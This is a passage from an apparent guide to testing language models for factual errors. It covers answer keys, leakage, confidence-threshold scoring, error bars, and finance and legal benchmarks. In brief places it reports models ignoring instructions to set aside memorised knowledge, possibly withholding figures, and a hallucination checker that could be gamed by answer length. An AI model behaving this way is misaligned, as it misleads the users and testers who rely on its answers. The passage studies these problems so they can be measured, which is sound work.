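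Their evidence comes from 64 questions about American voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and supplied the answers, which the law generally settles. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a doctor answered them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, answered both sets. An automatic system then gave every answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score, where higher values meant a greater risk of hallucination.

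On voting, the consultant's answers had a better (lower) total than the model's, at 9.2 against 11.0. On medicine, the doctor's answers did considerably worse than the model's. The system penalised answers that made many factual claims and rewarded references to evidence. By the system's measure, the doctor made about three times as many claims per answer, and he cited nothing. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he named medical school.

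Norman and colleagues blame the specialist's late involvement. The scoring system seems at least as much to blame, because it would probably have penalised a doctor's normal way of speaking no matter who wrote the questions. The study also compares two different fields, with one specialist in each, so it cannot isolate the effect of involving specialists early. It is better evidence for having specialists check the grading and for testing the grader on their own answers. If a qualified accountant scores poorly, the tester should fix the grader before using it on a model.

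For a finance test, one accountant can write each question and record the answer with the source document, page, unit and period. A second accountant should answer it without seeing the first answer. If they disagree, they should reword the question or drop it. The rate of disagreement shows how far to trust the results. If two accountants differ on 5% of the questions in the final test, a model's measured error rate of 4% may come mostly from errors in the answer key.

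People can sometimes check answers about themselves more thoroughly than an outsider could. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus asked models for his own biography and marked the results himself. He found invented research groups and a wrong doctoral supervisor, among other errors. A company's finance department could do the same with questions about its own accounts, although one company is too small a sample to estimate a general error rate.

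Language models can do some of the grading if people check a sample. Monperrus also gave five models a list of known false statements and asked which of them appeared in each biography. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of them with few false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini found only 34%. Real grading is harder because it requires finding errors without such a list.

Specialists are expensive, at several hundred dollars an hour in medicine or law. Norman and colleagues reply that a test, once written, can be used on every later model until the knowledge changes. That argument is good for tests of definitions and past figures, but weaker for tests of tax rules, which may change every year.

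### Give each question one right answer

Many questions that look precise have several defensible answers. A model that gives one of them may still be marked wrong, and the error rate then includes faults in the test. The table lists some common cases.

| Problem | More than one possible answer | One answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year | What was Nvidia's revenue in 2024? | What revenue did Nvidia report for the financial year that ended in January 2024? |
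| Restated accounts | What was the company's net income for 2021? | What net income for 2021 did the company give in its original 10-K, before any restatement? |
| Unit | What was Tata Consultancy Services' revenue in its 2022 annual report? | What was its consolidated revenue in that report, in crores of rupees? |
| Share splits | What was Apple's closing share price on 31 January 2014? | What was it on that day, without adjusting for later share splits? |

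In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take similar care with economic statistics. Their prompts specify each statistic's name and unit, whether to use the headline or core version, and whether growth is over a month or a year. Governments revise many economic figures after publication, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the earliest estimate of American economic growth and compared its answer with the first published number.

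A question about a past share price is ambiguous if it doesn't say whether to adjust for later share splits, and this may explain some of the errors Lopez-Lira and colleagues found. Without earlier prices as a guide, GPT-4o's average error was 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple. The researchers suggest that such differences could come from the length of a company's price history or its prominence in the training text. But Apple also split its shares four times between 1990 and 2023, while Meta did not split its shares at all. Most financial websites lower old prices to allow for later splits, so a model that had learned the adjusted prices would give answers far below the original ones. GPT-4o's prices for Apple were 35% too low on average. When the researchers supplied the two previous month-end prices, which would reveal the right scale, the average error fell to 6%. The supplied prices could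 also have helped the model recall nearby ones, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The test also needs a tolerance wide enough to accept sensible rounding but narrow enough to reject the most likely wrong answers. If revenue rose from $1,000 million to $1,040 million, a tolerance of 1% would reject the previous year's figure, but one of 5% would accept it. The tester can check each answer against the previous year's figure, the restated figure and the nearest similar line in the accounts.

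Real users will still ask vague questions, and a test with only precise ones would miss how a model handles them. Kalai and colleagues note that a question can depend on context found in neither the prompt nor the response, as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. Testers can keep a separate group of questions in users' own wording. An answer to one of these should count as right if it states a reasonable assumption, such as which financial year it covers, or asks the user to clarify.

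### Include questions that have no answer

Some questions should be about companies that do not exist, figures that a real company never published, or years before a company was founded. The right response is to point out the problem or decline to answer.

Each unanswerable question should have a similar answerable one, because a model that declined everything would get all the unanswerable ones right. For example, a question about the revenue of an invented Ohio valve maker could go with one about a real manufacturer of similar size. A specialist has to confirm that a figure is unpublished, since a number missing from the annual report may appear in an investor presentation.

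These questions belong in a separate stratum. If they made up a fifth of the test and a model answered all of them, they alone would add 20 percentage points to the share of questions it got wrong, even if its users almost never asked such questions.

### Keep the answers from leaking

A test can look too easy because the answers were in the model's training data. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the test's purpose. A closed-book test of past revenue is supposed to measure what the model learned from filings and news, so the training data can include the filings but not the test's exact questions and answers. In a forecasting test, any memory of the outcome spoils the result.

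To prevent the questions from leaking into training data, the tester can keep most of them private and use a service that does not train on what customers send. Privacy conflicts with Norman and colleagues' call for open benchmarks, which let outsiders check the results, but the tester can still publish the method and a sample of the questions for them to inspect. Writing new questions from filings published after a model's training cutoff also prevents leakage. The model cannot know those answers from memory, so such questions do not test recall, but they can test whether it declines to answer or how well it reads a document.

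Leakage is a serious problem for anyone who tests forecasts on past data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compared GPT-4o's recall of information from before and after October 2023, when its training data ended.

| Task for GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of a day's front-page headlines | 98% right | 29% right |
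| S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 with the two previous days' levels supplied, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| The same task, direction of the day's change | 81% right | 54% right |

The last two rows show why the choice of measure matters. When the prompt included recent levels, the average error was small even after the cutoff, because share indexes usually move little in a day. Only the model's accuracy in predicting the direction of the change reveals that it remembered outcomes from before the cutoff.

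Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it for economic growth rates. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the average error was 0.11 points for 1990 to 2010 and 0.05 points for later years. When it also appeared in the user's message, the model declined to answer 38 of the 51 questions about later years. The researchers argue that even a worse forecast would not prove that the instruction had worked, because the model might be withholding figures it had memorised.

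Removing names and dates does not reliably hide a company's identity either. GPT-4o identified the company in 66% of anonymised earnings calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. From a call with no names, numbers, places or dates, it worked out that the speaker ran Ethan Allen and that the call was from the first quarter of 2018. Short texts reveal less. From single anonymised headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 7.0% it would have achieved by always naming the company with the most headlines.

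Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a way to measure the problem. They give a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third choice. The recall score is

recall score = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability the model gives to each reply. In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by about 318% in a day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any news. A forecast from the original headline would therefore be worthless as evidence of skill.

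Across many companies, the model's ratings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, and more strongly when the recall score was high. A rise of one standard deviation in the score strengthened the link by about 32%. This effect disappeared for 2024, after the model's training cutoff, which is good evidence that memory contributed to the earlier results. The score measures whether the model commits to a direction, not whether that direction is correct. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some services do not provide.

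False memories can also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that forecasts that differed from market prices were associated more with confidently wrong recall of related past facts than with missing recall. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research in which models roughly remembered when economic statistics came out but were sometimes wrong by several days. A model that makes this mistake could use a figure that was not yet public on the date of the supposed forecast.

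The cleanest solution is to ask each question before its answer exists. Zhao and colleagues had four models with web search estimate 16 American economic statistics every hour until their official release. Over six months, GPT-5 matched the consensus of professional economists on a combined score. When the researchers let a model continue for five days after a release, its estimates quickly settled on the published number, so asking after the release would have tested how well it could search. The drawback is that results come slowly, since a statistic published once a quarter gives only four a year.

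### Score with a stated confidence threshold

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which suits only users for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues propose instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

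If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score, and so beats abstaining, exactly when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3. At t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points.

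| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The threshold can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose that model A answers all 100 questions on a test, getting 80 right and 20 wrong, while model B gets 60 right and 4 wrong and declines 36. With t = 0.5, A leads by 60 points to 56. If both gave the same responses with t = 0.75, B would lead by 48 to 20, and with t = 0.9, B would lead by 24 to −100.

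Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to base the penalty on real harm in a public benchmark, because the harm differs between users. A team testing for its own use doesn't have this problem. If an unnoticed wrong figure does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 5 points, which gives a confidence threshold of 5/6, or about 83%.

The threshold has to appear in the prompt, or the score will partly measure how well each model guesses the tester's preference. A model may ignore the stated threshold, so the test is worth running at two or three. At t = 0.9, at least about 90% of the answers a model gives should be right. If it answers the same questions at every threshold, stating one has no effect, and the user will need another way to filter its answers. The tester should also keep the counts of right, wrong and declined answers.

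### Weight the results by the question mix

Suppose a test finds that a model gets 8% of questions about large companies wrong, 20% of those about medium-sized companies and 45% of those about small ones. Two teams plan to use the model. One manages a fund that invests in large companies, and the other looks for small companies to buy.

| Company size | Share wrong | First team's questions | Second team's questions |
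|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8% | 80% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Small | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall share wrong** | | **11.7%** | **30.1%** |

For the fund, the calculation is 0.80 × 8% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 45%, or 11.7%. The same model will give the other team wrong answers more than twice as often. If the test had equal numbers of questions about each size, its unweighted average would be 24.3%, which is incorrect for both teams. Weighting each stratum by its share of a team's questions gives the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. To find the error rate among only the questions it answers, the tester should first weight the numbers of right and wrong answers and then calculate the rate from those, since the model may decline more often in some strata.

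Error rates across the strata may not follow this pattern. In Shah and colleagues' revenue study, the models gave wrong answers slightly more often for larger companies because they declined fewer questions about them. Testers therefore need to measure the rates rather than assume them.

The number of questions in each stratum depends on what the team wants to know. With 100 for each company size, the 95% margins of error would be about 5 points for large companies, 8 for medium ones and 10 for small ones. The fund's overall rate would be 11.7% plus or minus 4.4 points. Dividing the same 300 questions in proportion to the fund's mix would narrow the overall margin to 3.5 points, but only 15 questions would concern small companies, with a margin of about 25 points. An equal split is usually better for finding weaknesses.

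### Use enough questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard method for estimating how much a score could vary by chance. For an error rate e measured on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

If a model answers 10% of 300 test questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. To halve the margin, the tester needs four times as many questions.

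The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A model with a true error rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly (0.97^100), so a perfect score on 100 questions doesn't rule out an error rate of about 3%. For small counts, testers can use exact intervals, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes in a free software library for comparing models.

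Related questions provide less information than independent ones. If a model confuses a company's financial years, it may get every question about that company wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was about three times the one that treats questions as independent. Suppose 300 finance questions cover 30 companies, ten questions each, and the results for the same company have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as large, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 points to 5.7. Asking one question about each of 300 companies avoids this.

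Comparing two models takes more questions than testing one. With independent samples, a tester needs roughly 690 questions per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If both models' errors overlap on 7% of the questions, about 340 shared questions would be enough.

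Comparing many models also raises the chance that one of them will look better by luck. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a general test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for comparing all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, were not statistically significant. He had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have found fewer gaps that were not significant.

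When specialists' time limits the number of questions, repeating each one can help, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In an example by Miller in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, so 300 questions asked twice are as informative as 450 asked once. The benefit soon levels off, since repetition cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of questions. The tester should average the results for each question rather than count the repeats as extra questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's responses vary, to get steadier scores. A test should use the settings that users will have.

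### Repeat the test when something changes

A new version of the model needs its own test, even if its maker calls it an improvement. In Monperrus's test, GPT-5 made no errors in his biography, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. The test covered only one person and one prompt, so the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that errors fall with every release. Testers should record the exact version, because a service can change the model without changing its name. If the old and new versions answer the same questions, testers can compare them question by question and detect smaller differences.

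A new prompt also needs a test, since an instruction to be helpful or brief can change how often a model declines to answer. Teams that try many prompts should set aside some of the questions until they have chosen a prompt. Otherwise they may choose one that happens to suit the questions they tested it on, and its score will be too high. Norman and colleagues recall a team that submitted 200 versions of its image-recognition system to a public contest in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined.

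Test writers need to add new questions and recheck old answers with each new year of data, because companies restate earlier accounts, rules change, and a question about "the latest annual report" has a different answer. The newest filings may also postdate the model's training, in which case the model should decline to answer closed-book questions about them.

The team does not always need a new test when users' questions change. If the fund manager in the example starts to follow more small companies, the existing error rates still apply, and only the weights need to change. The team needs new questions only if users start asking about a stratum that the test did not cover, such as companies in another country.

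## Testing answers that rely on documents and tools

Many teams give a model filings, a search tool or a database instead of relying on its memory. The model can then read a figure it never learned, but it still has to choose the right document, line item, period and accounting term. Those choices depend partly on its familiarity with the field, so it can still give a wrong answer when it has good documents.

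### What retrieval and tools changed in 2023

In an early study, *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) tested models on finance questions with and without outside help. The models, all now long out of date, had to expand 192 acronyms, name the companies behind more than 1,000 stock symbols, explain 160 obscure terms and give past share prices. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat.

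| Task | From memory | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms expanded correctly | 74.8% | 90.8% |
| Stock symbols matched to the right company | 16.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct statements in explanations of terms | 64.7% | 90.5% |
| Share prices | No correct prices | 100% correct requests to a price service |

In the first three tasks, the model had passages from Wikipedia to help it answer. The researchers also took the acronyms from a Wikipedia list and checked the explanations against Wikipedia pages, so the model had access to much the same text as the grader. Documents that match the questions less closely would probably help less. The stock symbols came from a different list, and the model still got about three in ten of them wrong.

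For share prices, the model had to write a request that gave a stock symbol, a date and a type of price. After seeing one example, it wrote 100% of the requests correctly. This figure does not cover mistakes a model might make when it reports the price to a user. If a user gives only a company's name, the model also has to know the symbol or look it up.

GPT-4 declined every question about share prices when it had no tool. It also declined 42.3% of the questions about stock symbols and got 90.4% of the rest right, so it answered about 52% of the full set correctly. In the acronym test, one answer marked wrong expanded TIF as "time in force", while the answer key had "tax increment financing". Traders use TIF for the length of time an order stays active, so both answers were valid.

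### How small errors add up

An open-book question usually takes several steps to answer. Suppose an analyst asks how much an Indian manufacturer's revenue grew in the year to March 2022, in billions of rupees and as a percentage. The table shows the five steps for answering this question, using invented figures.

| Step | Right result | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find the filing | The annual report for the year to March 2022 | The previous year's report |
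| Find the figures | Consolidated revenue of 8,400 crore rupees, up from 7,500 crore | Total income, or the revenue of the parent company alone |
| Convert the unit | 84 billion and 75 billion rupees | 840 billion and 750 billion rupees |
| Calculate | A rise of 9 billion rupees, or 12% | Dividing by 84 instead of 75, which gives 10.7% |
| Report | The rise, with the right unit and year | The right number with the wrong year |

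If a model gets each step of a five-step question right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole question right about 86% of the time (0.97^5). To reach 95% overall, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time. On a 20-step question, 97% accuracy at each step would give only about 54% overall.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A confusing report may cause several mistakes in one answer, so the same number of mistakes affects fewer answers. If each of five steps succeeds 97% of the time, the share of answers with no mistakes could be as low as 85% if no answer contains more than one mistake, or as high as 97% if every answer with a mistake fails at all five steps.

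A tester can find the weakest step by asking the same questions several times and doing more of the work for the model each time. Suppose accuracy is 70% when the model has to search for the filing, 84% when it receives the right filing, 92% when it receives the right page, and 97% when it receives the figures. Failing to find the filing then lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points, and failing to find the page lowers it by 8. Better arithmetic could add at most 3 points.

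Familiarity probably matters most in the first two steps. A model trained on many Indian reports is more likely to check which of the two sets of accounts it is reading, the parent company's or the whole group's.

### Short excerpts with tables

The easiest open-book tests, such as FinQA and TAT-QA, give the model a short passage and a table that contain the answer. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average question comes with about 1,000 tokens of text in FinQA and about 590 in TAT-QA. A model can misread the table or choose the wrong formula, but it cannot open the wrong year's report. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can use the right document when given it, but almost no evidence that it can find that document.

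FinanceBench covers more of the work because its questions concern whole company filings. A tester can give the model the right page, the full filing or a tool that searches many filings, and each option makes the same question harder than the one before. A FinanceBench score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which option the tester used.

### Long filings and automatic checkers

PHANTOM tests whether a model can tell if an existing answer is faithful to a filing. Some teams use a second model to check answers in this way before users see them. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how PHANTOM was built. Its developers took passages of about 500 tokens from four types of American filing and used Llama 3.3 70B to write a faithful answer and a hallucinated one for each question. Human experts checked some of these answers. The developers then surrounded each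 passage with real filing text, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. The models being tested did worse as the text grew longer.

A checker could exploit differences in answer length in this benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones had at most 55. A program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would therefore be right about 75% of the time without reading the filing.

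The hallucinations also lack variety. PHANTOM classes 81.3% of them as misrepresentations of the source and only 0.8% as contradictions. Chen and colleagues therefore generated new ones in nine categories, including wrong names, numbers and dates, invented regulatory requirements and faulty reasoning. They kept only the answers that a separate check confirmed contained the intended error, which left 4,086 examples.

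The first checker tested classified 80.2% of the examples correctly, but the share of hallucinations it missed ranged from 5.3% in its best category to 46.8% in its worst. A bank that relied on the overall accuracy could have a checker that catches altered numbers but misses many errors of another type. The checker named the right category in only 44.7% of cases and never used two of the nine categories.

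The length of the filing text had no relation to how often this checker missed an error, which differs from the earlier PHANTOM result. The checker missed hallucinated answers more often when they were large rewrites of the correct answer than when they made small changes to it. One possible reason is that a changed number directly conflicts with a sentence in the filing, while a rewritten answer can add claims that no sentence contradicts.

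Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions so that the checker decided whether an answer was hallucinated before choosing a category. Accuracy rose to 95.6%, and the checker named the right category 56.1% of the time. But the instructions also gave the checker the correct answer, which a team would not have in normal use. The examples also came from hallucinations made on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about how often the checker would flag a faithful answer. A team that wants to use such a checker should test it without giving it the correct answers, on every type of error that matters to its work.

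### Calculations across several financial statements

Tong and colleagues tested whether models can correctly combine figures from several statements, a step that causes many of the errors in longer tasks. Their benchmark, FinIndices, uses the reports of 829 listed companies and follows Chinese accounting conventions. Each question comes with full balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements, totalling about 16,000 tokens on average. The researchers often added reports for periods that the question did not need.

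Some questions ask for one value, and others ask for a table averaging about eight values, all of which must be right. The researchers asked each question with and without the formula for the financial indicator. The table gives accuracy on the 640 test questions for four models that now have successors.

| Model | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
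|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

Even with a formula, a model needs to interpret accounting terms correctly. One question asks for the total invested capital of Fute Technology. The formula removes interest-free liabilities, but the balance sheet does not identify them. The right answer adds 1,000.0 million yuan of equity to 154.0 million of loans, leases and other interest-bearing debt, for a total of 1,154.0 million. Notes payable of 215.0 million sound like debt but are normally interest-free bills to suppliers. A model that included them would give a figure 19% too high, even if its arithmetic were correct.

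Other errors concern the period. Chinese companies' interim reports give totals since the start of the year, so a model that needs the last twelve months has to calculate

last twelve months = current year to date + last full year − same part of last year

One model had to use a table to compare a company's net assets with those on the same date a year earlier. It instead used the figure from the start of the financial year, which was in the next column, and reported a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. Smaller models also made unit errors. One found the right values but misplaced the decimal point, giving −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

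Tong and colleagues conclude from the drop without formulas that models lack accounting knowledge. This probably explains part of the drop, but some indicators also have more than one accepted definition. For example, the benchmark uses a 360-day year to calculate how quickly a company sells its inventory. A model that used 365 days would be marked wrong even if it understood the indicator. A fairer test would state the convention without giving the formula, as in "use a 360-day year and average balances".

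Accuracy is lower for tables than for single values, but this does not establish their further claim that producing a table makes models reason worse. If Gemini had a 79.6% chance of getting each value right, independently of the others, it would get a whole table of eight values right only 16% of the time. It got 70.7% of the tables right, so its errors must have clustered in a few tables, or the values in the tables must have been easier. The researchers' examples of models taking shortcuts in tables are better evidence for the claim, although the examples compare questions about different companies.

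The benchmark also shows how much a careful answer key can matter. Three experts checked the test questions and corrected the answers. Gemini's accuracy on tables with formulas was 70.7% on the test set but 26.6% on a separate development set, for which the paper describes no such check. Wrong answer keys probably explain much of the difference. A team that generates its test automatically and skips the expert check could wrongly conclude that a good model performs poorly.

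### Finance questions in several languages

FinMMEval, a set of public competitions held in 2026, shows how much exam knowledge and document work can differ. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on multiple-choice questions from finance exams, 200 each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. The best systems scored 97.5% in English and Arabic, 96.5% in Chinese and 92.0% in Hindi. Random guessing would have scored 25% to 28%.

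The leader in English, Chinese and Arabic used Google's Gemini with web search. Another team used GPT-5.2 without search or examples and scored 83.0% in English, 77.0% in Chinese and 87.0% in Hindi. Search may explain some of the difference, but the systems also used different models. The questions came from existing research collections, so a system with web access might have found some of them online. Each language had different questions, so the lower score in Hindi is not evidence that models know less about finance in Hindi.

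The second task is closer to an analyst's work. Each of its 256 questions comes with financial statements and with news in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek, and the system has to write a short answer in English. The best score was 31.18%, according to Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*. It would be easy to conclude that systems got more than two thirds of the answers wrong, but the score measures shared words:

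F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference that appear in the system's answer. If the reference is "Revenue rose 8% to $540 million", the answer "Revenue rose 8% to $450 million" would score 83% despite getting the revenue wrong, while the correct answer "Sales were $540 million, up 8%" would score 50%.

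Xie and colleagues warn that the measure does not represent factual correctness. The organisers published only one overall score for each system, so the results also can't show whether models read Greek news less reliably than English news. A team with documents in several languages would learn more by asking the same question about translated versions of one document.

### Agents that find the filings themselves

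An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and decides which tools to use. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, runs a benchmark called Finance Agent in which models have to find filings as well as read them. The company has revised the benchmark several times.

| Date | Version | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First | o3 | 48.3% |
| May 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
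| June 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% |
| November 2026 | 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% |

The first score comes from a report by The Decoder, which adds that o3 cost $3.69 per answer. The May 2026 score comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. The score fell between May and June because the test was harder. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes stricter limits on rounding and questions that need several documents. The rise to 69.5% also spans two versions, so changes to the test could explain part of it.

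Version 2 has 927 questions written to the standard of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. All published scores come from 450 of these, which the company keeps private. The model can search the database of American filings and the web, download pages, query the text it has downloaded, use a calculator and look up share prices. It has two hours for each question. Three models from different companies grade each answer against a list of weighted points. An answer that misses any essential point scores zero.

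In June, models did best at tasks that mostly involve finding and summarising information. The top scores were above 70% for comparing results with forecasts and for general questions about company reports. They were between 45% and 50% for adjusting figures so that companies were comparable. The best score was only 23% for building financial models and for analysing the prices paid in past takeovers. These last two tasks have the most steps, so their low scores fit the arithmetic of the five-step example. They also require conventions that the question does not state, such as adding exploration costs back to an oil company's earnings.

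Partial credit hides some errors. When an answer had to satisfy every point to earn credit, scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, and the best model got about 46% of the questions completely right. An analyst who will forward the answer unread needs the stricter score, though partial credit might matter more to one who plans to check and finish the work.

Some failures were near misses. One question required estimating a company's value from its future cash flows. Claude Opus 4.7 used 12 rounds of tool calls and met most of the grading criteria. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, used 34 rounds, and its numbers were close to the expected ones but not close enough to earn credit.

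At least one failure seems to be partly the fault of the answer key. American health insurers have to pay rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. One question was whether the insurer Centene had to pay a rebate for 2020 or 2025. A model calculated that Centene as a whole had spent 86.2% and 91.9% of its premiums on care, both above the minimum. It then pointed out that the rules apply to each plan in each state, and cited a newspaper report of an $87.5 million rebate in Missouri in 2025. According to the answer key, Centene owed no rebate in either year, and the model scored 60%. If the newspaper report is right, the model's answer was better than the key.

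### Finance tests compared with general ones

A model's general ability does not determine how well it does on Finance Agent. The table compares models' October 2026 scores on the Vals Index, which combines several kinds of professional task, with their November scores on Finance Agent. The index scores come from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, and the Finance Agent scores come from its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

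| Model | Vals Index | Finance Agent 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% | 60.6% |

MiMo V2.6 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was 8 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the general Vals Index but 4 points ahead on finance. It cost $0.18 per question, compared with $7.82 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is imperfect because the Vals Index includes finance. The gap between two models also differed when the general index came from another company. GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis' general index and almost 6 points behind it on Finance Agent.

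OpenAI's newest models did worse on this test than their general rank suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra came 27th, with 60.8%, behind several small and cheap models. Meta's Muse Ember scored 63.8% at $0.06 per question. The scores do not show why. A model might know less about accounting, search less thoroughly or leave out points the graders expected, and each problem would need a different remedy.

Small differences near the top of the November list mean little. The first eight models were within 2.3 points of each other, and the 95% margin of error for each score is about 4 points if the test still has 450 private questions.

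Scores on other finance tests changed much less than scores on general ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test designed to be hard for AI. It also gives early 2026 scores on several Vals AI tests.

| Test | Task | Best score | 15th-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxEval | Answer tax questions and explain the reasoning | 77.1% | 74.2% |
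| MortgageTax | Extract details from images of tax certificates | 69.4% | 65.9% |
| CorpFin | Answer questions about credit agreements, some over 200 pages long | 68.3% | 63.1% |
| Finance Agent 1.1 | Research companies with tools | 63.3% | 50.6% |

On TaxEval, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, less than 3 points behind the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tax knowledge may have improved less than other abilities, or scores may be limited because some of the remaining questions have disputed answers or graders reject good ones. CorpFin seems to have reached a similar limit. Its best score by August 2026 was only 73.2%, yet Vals AI's *CorpFin* page describes the test as saturated, and the company no longer runs it on new models. A score that stops rising at 73% doesn't mean that models have mastered credit agreements, and specialists would have to read the remaining failures to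 find out whether the models or the test caused them.

The model Kimi K2.5 came first on CorpFin and 15th on Finance Agent. Both tests involve long financial documents, but CorpFin supplies the agreement, while in Finance Agent the model must find its own sources.

The results suggest that the best systems have nearly closed the gap on exam questions, especially with search. Of the tasks analysts do, models are best at simple retrieval from filings, but they still make too many mistakes for anyone to use their answers unchecked. The largest remaining gaps are in tasks that combine many figures under unstated conventions, and scores on general benchmarks do little to predict them.

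### Legal research with retrieved documents

Legal research tools also make errors when they retrieve documents. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial tools that search legal databases and found wrong answers in about 17% to 33% of queries. Earlier Stanford tests of models without documents found higher error rates, but they used different questions, so the difference does not measure the effect of retrieval. Both sets of results are now old.

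A newer test, CaseLaw v2, gives models the documents, so they don't have to search for them. According to Stanford HAI, it uses recent American and Canadian court decisions, most of them later than the models' training data and hard to obtain in bulk. In early 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 73.4% accuracy. The older GPT-4.1 came second with 69.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 66.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 62.1%. Newer models were evidently not always better at this kind of work. These scores can't be compared directly with the error rates of the research tools, because the tasks and grading differ.

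On CaseLaw, models often relied on general knowledge instead of the supplied documents, even when instructed not to. Prior knowledge can therefore make answers worse in an open-book test. A model may state the usual legal rule even though the court in the supplied case made an exception. In finance, a model might similarly give a famous company's revenue from its training data instead of the restated figure in the document.

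To check whether a model is using the filing it was given, a tester can change a figure in a copy of the filing, along with any totals that depend on it, and ask for that figure. If the model gives the original number, it has answered from memory. This test works best with large companies, whose figures the model is more likely to have learned.

### When the documents lack the answer

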